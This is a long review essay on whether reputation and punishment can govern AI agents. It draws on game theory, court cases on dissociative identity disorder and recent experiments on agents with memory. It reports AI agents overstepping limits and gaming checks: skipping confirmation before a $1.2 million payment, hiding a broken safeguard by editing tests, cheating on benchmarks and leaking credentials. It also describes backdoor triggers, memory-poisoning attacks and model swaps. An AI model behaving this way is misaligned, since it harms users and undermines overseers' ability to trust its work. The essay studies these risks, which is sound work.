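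*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviews experiments in which people could give money to partners who could never return the favour. Many players were more than twice as likely to give if they knew others would hear about it. But some gave even when they knew nobody would, so reputation appears to add to people's inner reasons for behaving well rather than replace them.

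Now let players change their names. Suppose that a player who has refused to help takes a new name before the next encounter with probability $a$. The next partner then learns of the refusal with probability

$$q_{\text{effective}} = q(1-a)$$

If $q$ is 0.6 and the cost and benefit are still 1 and 4, helping can survive only while $a$ is below about 0.58. If new names are free, every refuser has reason to take one. Then $a$ is 1, the effective $q$ is 0, and no benefit is large enough to sustain helping.

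This calculation is a simplification. Nowak and Sigmund's players cannot change their names, and the formula assumes that people keep trusting names with no record, though in practice they would soon become suspicious of newcomers.

### Why honest newcomers pay for the cheats

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much that suspicion lowers players' payoffs. In their model, members of a large population play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. The payoffs are the same as in the guilt simulations, so a player who defects against a cooperative partner gains one extra point. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Anyone can look up the full history of any name.

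If players have to keep their names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates with everyone, including newcomers, except with a player who broke the rule in the last round. The same rule makes cheating worthwhile when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name, and others will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

A harsher rule, under which all players stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, would deter cheating in theory. But people press the wrong key or lose their internet connection, and a few enjoy wrecking things. In a large population, somebody defects almost at once, and cooperation ends.

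A system of dues does survive such mistakes. Veterans cooperate with one another but often defect against newcomers, who must cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans must defect in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers. At that rate, a player who cheats and returns under a new name can expect to lose the one point gained by cheating.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable. The best average payoff per round is roughly

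$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

compared with 1 if everybody cooperated. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, or players would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to move points from newcomers to veterans. Honest newcomers have done nothing to deserve this, but nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

In real markets, too, newcomers get worse terms than people with established reputations. On eBay in the 1990s, some sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and trust the other to do the same. Distrust can also affect newcomers emotionally. After a girl who gave her age as 15 spent months deceiving an online group for parents of premature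 babies, the group began checking that its members were telling the truth about being such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

With a tenth of the players leaving each round, the best average payoff is about 0.95. Each player loses about half a point in total, however long they stay, which matters a great deal to someone who stays for four rounds but hardly at all over a hundred. The proof doesn't cover populations where much more than a tenth of the players leave each round, but an AI agent created for one task and then deleted would have no later rounds in which to recover its dues.

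The players in this model use one name at a time, but someone with a thousand names can have them trade with each other and leave high ratings, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Dues do little to deter this, because the attacker's new names can pay them to the old ones. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful method of calculating reputations is immune to this attack if it treats all names alike. This is because an attacker with enough free names can build a copy of the whole market, with invented buyers praising invented sellers and the same pattern of ratings as the real one. Software agents make the attack easier, because one program can create, run and coordinate all the names.

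### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains one point whatever their record. In a market, a seller with a better record handles more of other people's money and so can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this. Its main example is AI agents that take payments over a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The ERC-8004 standard, proposed in August 2025, gives each of these agents a public identifier and a place to collect feedback, but doesn't tie the identifier to a known person or company.

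In the model, an agent's reputation consists of a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it. Together they determine $v$, the amount of customers' money the agent handles in each period. An honest agent earns a fee $f$ on every dollar. A dishonest one takes a share $\theta$ of the money, and in the simplest version it then starts again under a new name that attracts little business. The temptation to cheat is the value of cheating minus the value of staying honest:

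$$\Delta = \left[\theta v - r + \beta V_{\text{new}}\right] - \left[f v - e + \beta V_{\text{kept}}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the cost of starting again, $e$ is the cost of providing good service, and $V_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{kept}}$ are what the new and old names will be worth next period. The discount factor $\beta$ is today's value of a dollar that arrives one period later. The agent cheats if $\Delta$ is positive.

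A better reputation increases both brackets, so it can make cheating either more or less tempting. The direction is easiest to see when reputations change very slowly. Fees from an honest career are then worth $fv/(1-\beta)$ in total, and temptation grows with reputation if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

In the researchers' standard settings, the agent can steal 70 percent of what it handles and earns a fee of 6 percent. A better reputation then makes cheating more tempting if $\beta$ is 0.9, because the right-hand side is 0.6, but less tempting if $\beta$ is 0.95, because the right-hand side rises to 1.2. Since $\beta$ is higher where customers arrive more often, the same agent might be safe to trust in a busy market and unsafe in a quiet one.

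Whether cheating is profitable depends on the cost of starting again as well as on this condition. The table gives an example with $\beta$ at 0.9 and the busiest agent handling $10,000 per period. On that scale, under the standard settings, starting again costs $500 and a new name gets $100 of business. The example also assumes the limiting case of slow change, in which the new name's business never grows.

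| Money handled per period | Honest, no deposit | Cheating, no deposit | Honest, 10% deposit | Cheating, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,354 | $2,280 | $1,951 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | $5,700 | $5,551 |

Without a deposit, the agent that handles $4,000 does slightly better by staying honest. Cheating becomes the better choice at about $4,500, and the agent with the best reputation gains $554 by cheating. A customer who sensibly chose the highest-rated agent would therefore be choosing the one with the most to gain from cheating them.

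The last two columns add a deposit of 10 percent of the money handled, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up the deposit costs an honest agent 3 percent of the deposit per period. Honesty then pays better than cheating for both agents, though the margin at $10,000 is only $149.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. The simple pattern held when reputations changed slowly. When they changed faster, temptation rose with reputation in some ranges and fell in others, so the inequality does not hold in every market.

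Another result is that cheating is generally profitable in more situations when a cheat can keep trading under its old name, with part of its record intact, than when it has to start afresh. A market where a theft does only slight damage to a long good record therefore deters cheating less than it could. New names weaken reputation because they are easy to build up again, and a cheat who keeps most of an old reputation has even less to rebuild.

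The model includes no data from real markets, and it treats the agent and whoever controls it as a single party that maximises profit. That description suits an operator better than a language model. An instance that ends with its task has no future fees to lose by stealing, but it also can't keep the money. Training may also lead a model to stay honest even when theft would be more profitable. The operator receives the fees, so it has the reason to weigh theft against future income, and it could tell an honest model to behave differently or replace it.

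Making new names harder to get would not stop an operator from changing the model behind an existing name. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an operator could build up a high reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. The new model would keep the name and the ratings earned by the previous one.

### Language-model agents that cannot change their names

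Researchers have also built reputation into groups of language-model agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which each agent stores its view, based on past dealings, of how others judge it, along with its own judgements of them. Direct encounters and gossip both update these records, and the network of connections between agents changes over time.

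Gossip raises $q$ in Nowak and Sigmund's formula. The formula does not include an agent's record of its own reputation, but that record may matter more here, because an agent without one might not know that it had a bad reputation.

RepuNet attaches these records to fixed agents, so it doesn't test what an agent would do if it could abandon a bad record. The apology experiments had a similar limit, since both copies of the model stayed in the game and were watched by the same partner. A better test would vary the price of a new name and let agents buy one after any round. If the theory holds for AI agents, cheaper names should lead to more cheating and worse treatment of newcomers. Agents that kept a bad name when a clean one was free would be acting on something other than concern for their reputation.

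### Fees and deposits

The obvious remedy for cheap names is to charge for them. Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee can replace dues with less waste, since the money only changes hands. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep poor players out. In one of their examples, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, and a tenth of all players leave each round. Deterring a wealthy cheat would take a fee of about 110 units, but a poor player could expect to gain only about 10 from the whole game. In a market of AI agents, the wealthy player might be a company with thousands of agents and the poor one a hobbyist with a single agent.

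Deposits burden honest players less, because they get their money back. But somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and Friedman and Resnick doubted that internet users would trust a central authority to do so. ERC-8183, a standard that developers proposed in February 2026, gives a similar role to an evaluator. The client pays in advance, and the software holds the money until the evaluator accepts or rejects the work. In the terms of *Tempting the Agent*, this should lower $\theta$, because the agent can't just take the payment and disappear. However, the client then has to trust the evaluator as well.

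A deposit also ties up money that an honest agent could have used for something else. If this costs more than $1-\beta$ per dollar per period, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for the busiest agents. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change very slowly and tying up the money doesn't cost more than the agent earns in fees. But it still lowers the quality of service that is most profitable for agents that stay honest, because extra business is worth less to them. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

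### Names that last

Friedman and Resnick preferred names that people cannot replace. An intermediary would give each person only one identifier per market. To protect privacy, the person would seal a chosen name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and sign the outside. The intermediary would check that this person had not applied before and sign the envelope unopened, and the carbon paper would copy its signature onto the name inside. Encryption can do the same electronically. Other players would cooperate only with certified names. Since a cheat could not get another certified name, newcomers would no longer have to accept poor treatment at first, and no player would have to reveal who they were.

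The scheme works because an intermediary can check that a person has applied only once, a check that makes little sense for AI agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that nobody can enforce one identifier per running copy of a model without tying each copy to particular hardware. They also report that only about 22 percent of organisations treat their agents as having separate identities, while about 46 percent run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, the key's activity log will not show which of them took a given action.

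Ramil and colleagues propose an identifier that ties an agent to a fingerprint of its model, a profile of its usual behaviour, its cryptographic keys, and a human who has authorised it to act. The behaviour profile is meant to catch an operator who swaps the model. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that a check at any single moment can do this reliably, since a model's answers vary. Checking behaviour over many tasks would be more reliable, but a substitute model could still steal from its first customer before anyone had enough results to notice the change.

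The threat model in that proposal assumes that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at almost no cost. The link to a responsible human therefore seems to be the main limit on how many names one party can hold. With that link, the arrangement is much like eBay's. The person or company behind the agent loses the customers and the deposit if the agent misbehaves, and so has a reason to correct or withdraw the agent.

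Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot govern language-model agents at all, and that operators should instead limit what agents can do and monitor them as they act. Their case is strong for agents that nobody is responsible for, at least while such agents have no legal identity of their own. It is weaker when a known company is responsible for the agent. A supplier whose model padded expense claims could lose its customers and would probably retrain the model, whether or not a penalty can matter to the model itself.

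## Courts, dissociative identity disorder and the punishment of AI agents

Hu and colleagues base their argument against reputation for AI agents on a comparison with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. People with this condition have two or more distinct identities, called alters, that take turns controlling their behaviour, and they have memory gaps that ordinary forgetfulness cannot explain. Hu and colleagues liken rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score. The score is recorded under one name, but the alter who takes out the next loan may not be the one who repaid the last.

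The score could still be a fair guide to how often loans in that name get repaid, if the same alters kept taking turns in roughly the same proportions. Deciding whom to blame for a particular act is harder, and courts have had to do that.

### A kidnapping and three legal tests

Early on 10 May 1991, a nurse named Bridget Denny-Shaffer walked into a hospital in Las Cruces, New Mexico, wearing a lab jacket. She introduced herself as a medical student called Linda and left with a newborn boy hidden under her arm. According to *U.S. v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), a federal appeals court opinion from the Tenth Circuit, she drove to Texas, told a former boyfriend that the baby was his, and then took him to her family in Minnesota. Police stopped her car in Albuquerque thirteen days after the kidnapping.

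Experts for both sides agreed that an alter called Rina, perhaps with another called Bridget, had controlled Denny-Shaffer's conduct. They disagreed about whether Gidget, her host (or dominant) identity, had knowingly taken part. The trial judge rejected the insanity defence because nobody had shown whether the alters in control knew that taking a baby was wrong. The judge found her guilty and sentenced her to 63 months in prison. The Tenth Circuit reversed the conviction, holding that the judge should also have considered evidence that the host was unaware of the crime.

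Stephen Behnke's *Assessing the Criminal Responsibility of Individuals with Multiple Personality Disorder* (1997) identifies three approaches in American decisions, including this "host" approach. The second considers only the alter in control. When Robin Grimsley, charged with drunk driving in Ohio, said that an alter called Jennifer had been driving, the court held Grimsley responsible because Jennifer was conscious and acting voluntarily. The third approach assesses every alter separately. A Hawaii court called for this but did not explain what should happen if some alters were guilty and others innocent.

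Legal scholars disagree about what alters are. Elyn Saks argues that they are enough like persons for the law to treat them as persons. In her view, a single innocent alter is usually reason to acquit, because prison would punish that alter too. Behnke regards alters as mental states of one person, closer to symptoms than to people. In his view, if that person formed a criminal intention and acted on it, they are guilty, even if they cannot remember the crime in another state.

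On a third view, the body is the unit of responsibility. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke defend a version of this view in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* (2001). Alters share one brain, and their memories probably lead back to some of the same childhood events from before the disorder began. The two scholars argue that these facts together are enough to make the alters one person.

Hu and colleagues cite this article for three tests of identity (continuity of memory, character and body) and conclude that agents fail all three. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke deny that continuity of memory or character is necessary for identity. A man with total amnesia still has the same parents and children. A drug addict who undergoes a religious conversion can still inherit from his grandfather, and is still guilty of his earlier crimes. If a change of character ended responsibility, criminals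 could plan to escape punishment by changing theirs. By this standard, a changeable persona would not be enough to excuse an agent.

The three views give different answers about the padded expense claim. Under the alter-in-control approach, a court would examine only the instance that invented the dinner. Saks's approach would also protect the other 999 instances, though an operator can delete one instance without affecting the rest, whereas a prison cannot hold one alter alone. The body view is the hardest to apply, because the weights are the closest thing to a shared brain, but no brain holds a thousand separate conversations at once. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke also assume that nobody else will ever have the same memories, which is false of any agent whose operator copies its notes.

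Hu and colleagues see the unsettled law on dissociative identity disorder as a sign that holding AI agents accountable is even harder. They may be right, but courts have reached verdicts without agreeing on a theory. At the 2003 retrial of William Greene in Washington State, experts argued over whether Greene had the disorder and whether a four-year-old alter called Tyrone had committed the crimes. An appeals panel later upheld Greene's convictions and life sentence, according to HeraldNet's *Man's life sentence upheld*.

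### Eight conditions and four features

The main argument does not depend on the legal comparison. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for reputation to work, and four features of language-model agents that they think prevent these conditions from being met.

| Condition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Customers later meet the same agent that earned the rating | No fixed boundary, free copying |
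| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Repeated dealings | The same agent returns and so has a future to protect | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
| Memory | The agent and the community both keep a record | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or hear reliable reports of it | Changeable persona, no fixed boundary |
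| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation costs the agent something and changes its conduct | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | No fixed boundary, free copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing an offender punished | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent has no fixed boundary because its operator can replace any part of it and keep the name. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Many agents with different names therefore differ only in their configuration, and several models can work together under one name.

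The persona also changes easily. A developer can assign a new one in a prompt or alter it by accident. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then behaved badly on unrelated prompts.

An agent's memory is detachable because an operator can edit or erase its notes, and outsiders can tamper with them too. One attack used only ordinary queries to plant false records in agents' memories, with a 98.2 percent success rate.

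Finally, copying an AI agent takes very little effort. This makes new names easy to create and also allows what Hu and colleagues call fork laundering. Someone questions a well-regarded agent often enough to build an imitation, then runs it under another name. The imitation behaves enough like the original to inherit some of its credibility without inheriting its record.

### Whether penalties matter to agents

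Sanction sensitivity is the condition closest to personal vulnerability. Hu and colleagues argue that exclusion has to hurt, noting that social exclusion activates a human brain region also involved in physical pain. But pain may be only one way of meeting the condition. The simulated players who lost points for guilt felt nothing, but the penalty still determined which strategies survived.

Language-model agents respond to costs in games. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute, and they contributed less when a later stage let them punish one another. The researchers then kept the payoffs the same but varied the sanction's name, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. Agents did not contribute less when it was called a "punishment" than when it was called a "deduction", so the researchers attribute the drop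 to the sanction's cost.

The agents were therefore sensitive to cost, but the punishment had the opposite of its intended effect. This may be partly because some of the models punished the wrong players. There was also little sign of retaliation, since how much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it handed out in the next.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) also found that having something to lose changed how agents behaved. They favoured agents with the same group label when being generous took nothing from them, but largely stopped when they could keep the points for themselves. After the group had betrayed an agent, a public reprimand by the other members repaired the damage better than an apology or returned points. Punishment can evidently affect agents that observe it, whatever its effect on the offender.

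Points matter to these agents because the game gives them a score to pursue. An instance that prepares expense claims normally has no such score, and an operator could add or remove one by changing a few lines of text. Agents can therefore be sensitive to sanctions, but what counts as a loss depends heavily on the task in a way that an employee's fear of losing a job does not.

### Four purposes of punishment

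The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed four purposes of punishment: deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation. Hu and colleagues argue that all four fail for language-model agents.

Their argument about deterrence includes a thought experiment called the "virtual jail", in which somebody writes into an agent's context window that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. This is a good reason to doubt that punishing one instance will restrain the next. But most people whom the law deters have never been to prison and only need to know the penalty when they make the choice. An operator can state the penalty for misconduct in the instructions that every instance reads.

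It is harder to find a penalty that the instance has reason to avoid. The operator can threaten to delete the agent next month, but the instance preparing today's claim will have ended by then anyway. It may still obey because it was trained to follow such threats, but it would then be following an instruction rather than being deterred.

Retribution requires an offender who can suffer and deserves to. Hu and colleagues follow the philosopher John Danaher in calling the mismatch between people's wish for retribution and the lack of a suitable offender the "retribution gap". Nobody has established whether a language model can suffer, but even if it can, the instance that padded the claim would be gone. Making another instance suffer would punish something that has the same dispositions but took no part in the act. Retribution therefore looks like the weakest of the four purposes when the offender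 is a short-lived instance.

The case against incapacitation is much less convincing. Hu and colleagues say that deleting an instance is useless because the operator can start an identical one within seconds. That is true, but a developer who controls the weights can withdraw the model everywhere at once, and a company can cancel an agent's access to its accounts. Withdrawing a model removes every copy with the same tendency, not just one offender as prison does. This stops working if the weights are public or the operator wants the misconduct to continue. Hu and colleagues also prefer advance constraints to reputation, and those constraints include shutting down agents that deviate, which is a form of incapacitation.

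Whether rehabilitation fails depends on what it means. If it means that the offender comes to understand the wrong and changes because of it, retraining does not qualify, because the developers make the change and the weights hold no record of the dinner. If it means only that offences become less frequent, retraining can achieve it in every copy of the model. Hu and colleagues use the first meaning, since they describe retraining as a technical process rather than moral growth. A company that wants accurate expense claims might be satisfied with the second.

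### The wish to punish

Members of the public also doubt that punishing AI would work, but many want to punish it anyway. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people, including 244 in a replication. Participants in the main study, all US residents, read about an offence in medicine or war committed by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the automated agents and 2.41 for the human. Participants thought the automated agents were barely aware of what they had done, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average.

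They also rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, whether punishing an automated agent would serve the usual purposes of punishment. The averages were −0.75 for deterrence and −0.89 for retribution, but 0.55 for reform, because many thought AI could learn from its wrongful actions. Hu and colleagues mention the doubts about deterrence and retribution but leave out the positive result for reform.

However, belief in reform does not seem to explain the wish to punish, since Lima and colleagues found no correlation between the two. People who expected deterrence or retribution to work tended to want more punishment, but the correlations were modest (0.34 and 0.28). Most participants wanted some punishment regardless.

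Respondents were also unwilling to give AI what legal punishment would require. Letting automated agents own assets, which a court could take to compensate victims, scored −0.96. Physical independence, which Lima and colleagues treat as a precondition for criminal punishment, scored −0.55. These views are not necessarily confused, since people may want to condemn a harmful act without thinking through a sentence, and they also held the systems' makers and supervisors responsible. The survey took place before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed.

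### Whether reputation needs a body

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the body. A human body persists, can suffer, and cannot easily be duplicated. Even the alters of a person with dissociative identity disorder share one body, while agents have none.

Corporations are an obvious counterexample, since they have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that people stand behind a corporation: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This accounts for corporate reputation but weakens the claim that the rated entity must have a body, since it is apparently enough for someone else to bear the loss. An agent with a known operator can meet that requirement as well as a corporation can.

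Hu and colleagues accept holding a person responsible for an agent's actions in today's commercial services, where an operator is easy to find. They expect this to work less well as agents delegate work to other agents, because the person blamed may have had little control over the outcome. In the extreme case, nobody is responsible. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that already control their own digital wallets and create further agents. A proposed "algorithmic corporation" would guarantee a human owner, but in their view it would only rearrange liability without making the agent care about its reputation.

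Even when an agent has no owner, it may be hard to punish because it has nothing to lose rather than because it has no body. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that large deposits could make false identities unprofitable, though they count this as economic regulation rather than reputation. That distinction seems weak when an agent loses its deposit because of a bad record.

They give a better answer to the objection that human identity is fluid too. They argue that people change, but nobody can copy them, reset them to an earlier state or secretly replace them with somebody else under the same name. They also respond to the charge that their comparison trivialises a serious disorder, saying that they are comparing problems of accountability, not what people with the disorder go through.

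### Stable characters and fixed agents

A trained character could meet the condition of behavioural continuity if it were stable enough, but models vary widely in how stable their characters are. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on unusual model behaviour, describes a Mistral model whose survival rate in a test was 95 percent with one persona and 15 percent with another. Haiku, a small Claude model, hardly changed. It resisted harmful instructions about its persona, but helpful ones also had little effect. In another case, an agent's account of who it was persisted after its context was reset, which suggests that the account came from the weights rather than from stored notes.

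Hu and colleagues reply that a character that engineers must maintain is a setting rather than a self. That may be right, but a customer who consults a rating wants to know how the agent will behave, and a well-maintained setting can be very predictable. A more serious objection is that some models behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appears, and this behaviour survived later safety training. A long record of honest expense claims would not reveal such a trigger if none of the claims contained it.

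Suppose an operator runs one copy of an agent and never changes its weights, instructions or tools. The boundary problem then mostly disappears, because customers meet the same configuration each time. The persona can still drift during a conversation, but each new session starts from the same place. If the operator also preserves the agent's notes, the memory is no longer detached in practice. The operator could still start a second copy, but that possibility alone does not harm the agent's record.

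These features therefore depend partly on what operators do, although Hu and colleagues call them structural. Customers would still need proof that the operator had changed nothing. One safeguard Hu and colleagues propose could provide this proof by cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration. If any part of the configuration changed, the agent would lose its reputation and need a new evaluation. This implies that an agent's reputation can be meaningful as long as its configuration stays the same.

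But the safeguard counts stored notes as part of the configuration, so an agent that recorded a lesson about invented dinners would lose its good rating for having learned something. Leaving the notes out would let it learn without losing its rating, but would also let a planted memory change its behaviour without affecting that rating. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that future models that keep learning during use might remember penalties better, but that their past conduct would be a poorer guide to what they do next. People face the same trade-off, though an employee's character rarely changes as much overnight as an agent's can after one edit to its notes.

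## Experiments on agents that accumulate memory

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have compared AI agents that have memory with agents that don't. In most of their experiments, the agents with memory broke more rules, often when nothing in the memory was false or malicious. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents fail to learn from their wrongs because they forget them.

### Why a rising count proves little

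An agent's violations can mount up over time even if it has no memory, so giving an agent a memory and counting its violations over a year of work is a misleading test. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this using 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Over the 20 months of emails, violations such as leaking private information or making unauthorized promises mounted up for agents with and without memory. Enron was heading for collapse in those months, and the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

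An accounts department would face the same problem if its agent padded more expense claims in December than in March. The agent may have become less honest, or it may have had more dinner claims to process.

### The same requests, a longer memory

To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues varied only what the agent remembered. They replayed a stream of office work and, after every 200 messages, froze the agent's memory and gave the agent the same 40 harmless requests. The test requests did not change the memory, and the same model also answered each of them without any memory.

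A response counted as a memory-induced violation if it was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. For a memory design $a$ that has stored $\ell$ messages, the violation rate is

$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}} U_a(x,\ell)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test requests, and $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 if request $x$ leads to a memory-induced violation and 0 otherwise.

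The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. The rate usually rose as the memory grew. On the invented streams, it reached 30 to 50 percent for designs that keep material for a long time and search all of it by meaning, but stayed at roughly 10 to 20 percent for a design that keeps only the most recent messages. Forgetting seems to have protected that agent. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, but the pattern was similar.

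Most of the failures look more like confusion than a loss of scruples. In one, a summary of two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. In another kind of failure, the agent included a detail from one person's file in a reply to someone else.

These percentages do not estimate how often such agents fail in a real office, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the answers was also too strict. In a sample that a human annotator checked, it attributed 161 violations to memory, and the annotator agreed about only 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors cannot produce a rising trend because they do not depend on how long the memory is. That is plausible,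 although a longer memory might give the judge more to misread.

The measure also leaves out any request on which memory turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. For a fairer comparison, the annotator's own verdicts on 855 pairs of answers can be used, with 177 answers judged unsafe with memory and 83 without. So in this sample memory roughly doubled the number of unsafe answers, even after allowing for any that it prevented.

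### Shuffled histories

The order of events matters to guilt. An employee who claims forty dollars for a dinner that never happened can make amends by repaying the money later, but handing over forty dollars before making the false claim would not count as amends.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether message order affected their agents by shuffling the messages before the agents stored them. They first shuffled blocks of 50 messages and then individual messages. The violation rate still trended upward in both cases. The main exception was a design that files memories in a tree of summaries, where shuffling individual messages substantially lowered the violation rate.

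For most of these agents, the past is a collection of records whose order matters little. A record's influence depends on whether it is in the store and whether the search finds it. But the messages were mostly unrelated requests from patients, students and colleagues, and the agents had no earlier wrongs to regret or repair. Order might matter more for an agent that was learning from its own misconduct.

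### Agents that rerun their own routines

The same researchers also tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and SecLaw, that run on a user's computer with access to its files, commands and passwords. In both systems, the agent keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and edits itself.

In a typical test, a user asks the agent to write a script that checks whether some services are working, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. In a later session, the user asks for the check. The agent finds and follows its note, exposing login credentials. The researchers planted unique strings as credentials, so they could detect a leak by searching for those strings instead of using a judge.

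The researchers filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated work between writing the routine and rerunning it. In all seven combinations of model and system tested, leaks became more common as the memory grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 10 percent on OpenClaw but reached 30 percent on SecLaw, a difference of four requests out of 20. No agent pointed out that the routine was unsafe.

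This resembles a bad habit, since the agent repeated a stored response without considering whether it was still a good idea. But a human habit grows stronger through repetition, while here the routine stayed the same and only the unrelated text around it grew. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect. A longer memory may draw the model's attention away from safety instructions, and ordinary talk of configurations and services may make handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but filling the memory with the same amount of text about gardening would help to do so.

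### How one permission becomes a standing rule

A routine can also start out as the right behavior. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor programming chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave a fresh instance the note and a far more serious task, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

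Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check before acting less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of trials and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The notes also led agents to skip safety checks that would not have involved the user.

The agents had usually written down more than the user had said. Of 599 notes, 93 percent were broader than the instruction behind them. Suppose an operator tells an agent that a parking meter gives no receipt, and the agent notes "receipts not needed". If $c_0$ is the situation in which the lesson holds, an agent that follows the shortened note exactly will go wrong with probability

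$$P(x \neq c_0)$$

where $x$ is the next situation it meets. If parking meters account for 2 percent of expenses, the note is wrong for the other 98 percent.

Careful wording would not solve the whole problem. Liang and colleagues also gave agents the full transcript of the earlier session, which recorded exactly what the user had said and when. Unsafe actions still rose to between 10 and 60 percent for the same two models. These agents must have drawn too broad a lesson while reading the transcript.

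The agents wrote their notes during programming tasks, but the notes increased unsafe actions about as much in everyday tasks as in programming. In this respect the notes are less like habits, which a change of setting can break.

A second experiment shows the difference between a note and a transcript more clearly. Agents repaired software tests that had gone out of date, so rewriting the tests was honest. After ten such sessions, they met a correct test that was failing because a safeguard was broken. In one case, the broken safeguard gave unknown users administrator powers. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82 percent of trials when it had its own notes, 1 percent when it had the transcripts, and 3 percent when it had no memory. Across the models, about four-fifths of the altered tests contained the same kind of edit that had been correct in the earlier sessions.

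The transcript is somewhat like episodic memory because it includes the occasion on which a lesson was learned, while the note keeps only the lesson, as semantic memory does. K.C. could be prudent with semantic memory alone, but he had learned when rules apply before his accident. Each time an agent uses a note that omits the occasion, it has to work out again when the lesson applies.

More capable models are not reliably safer. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, notes from honest repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent, but raised the older Sonnet 4.6's rate by only 4 points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18 to 19 percent. A later experiment on criticism showed that Fable 5 was not resistant to every kind of note.

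### Experience from harmless work

Liang's users had asked the agents to skip something. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, instead had agents store experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of those requests than before they stored the experience.

A possible explanation is that any extra text distracts a model from its safety training. To test this, the researchers replaced the stored experience with additional instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests the agents carried out.

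| Model | No stored experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length made little difference here, so the effect must come from the content. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which stored experience had made a safe response unsafe, and most involved instructions on how to get something done. A memory built from completed tasks contains many examples of continuing a task and few of stopping.

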